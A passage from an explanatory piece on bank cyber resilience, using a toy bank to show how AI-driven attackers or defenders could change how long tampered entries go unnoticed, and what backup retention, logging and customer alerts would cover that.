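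AISI staff had several models look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own cloud systems, and every model found something worth fixing. A similar exercise at a bank would show whether its vault really is separate from its network before an intruder could find out.

Defensive AI that acts by itself can disrupt a bank's services. ESRB's report says that a firm overwhelmed by incidents must either leave attackers inside for longer or let software respond immediately, at the risk of interrupting services. A program that cut the toy bank off from the card network at every suspicious sign might reduce the detection delay to an hour. But if it were wrong once a month, customers would regularly be unable to pay for their shopping, and managers would soon switch it off. The bank could instead let the program stop new copies from replacing old ones whenever it suspects tampering, so that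 a false alarm would only use up some disk space.

### If the delay halves, doubles or triples

The table below applies each change to four typical delays at the toy bank. Each cell gives the delay in days and the newest kind of copy that is still clean. As in the earlier retention example, the bank keeps daily copies for 30 days and monthly copies for a year, and the intruder cannot reach either. The 11 days in the second row is the median time an intruder stayed in Mandiant's investigations, and it is only a rough substitute for the age of a false entry. The other figures are invented.

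| What exposes the false entry | Delay halves | As now | Delay doubles | Delay triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card network's file | 1, daily | 2, daily | 4, daily | 6, daily |
| Security staff find the intruder | 5.5, daily | 11, daily | 22, daily | 33, monthly |
| A customer complains | 22.5, daily | 45, monthly | 90, monthly | 135, monthly |
| The yearly audit | 100, monthly | 200, monthly | 400, none | 600, none |

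Daily copies alone would fail in eight of the 16 cases, and monthly copies would cover six of those eight. In the other two, the tampering was already slow to discover, and AI has made it slower. The bank could cover these too by keeping one copy from each year for seven years. Full replay would then take weeks, because a large bank would need about 25 days to process 600 days of entries at the speeds Ko and colleagues measured.

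AI is unlikely to change all four rows by the same factor. The first row should hardly change, because the card network sends its file on a schedule regardless of who the intruder is. AI could change the second row most directly, in either direction, because that row depends on both the attacker's skill at hiding and the bank's monitoring. The third and fourth rows depend on Ana and the auditors, who would work at about the same speed, but AI could lead to more false entries that only they can find.

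A bank may not need an old copy if it has a complete log that the intruder could not alter. The bank can post a correcting entry even 600 days later and then recalculate the interest and fees. Old copies matter most when someone has overwritten balances directly or tampered with the log.

The bank can also shorten the time in the third row in two ways that do not need AI. First, it can record each customer's instruction in the vault before the core system receives it, and compare the day's entries with those instructions every night. A transfer from Ana to Cy that Ana never ordered would stand out by the next morning, however ordinary it looked. If the intruder had used Ana's own login, the instruction would exist and the comparison would find nothing. For that case, the bank can message Ana whenever money leaves her account, using a system that the core's administrators do not control. Thieves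 hid payment confirmations from Bangladesh Bank's staff for a weekend by tampering with one computer, but hiding messages on a million customers' phones would have been much harder.
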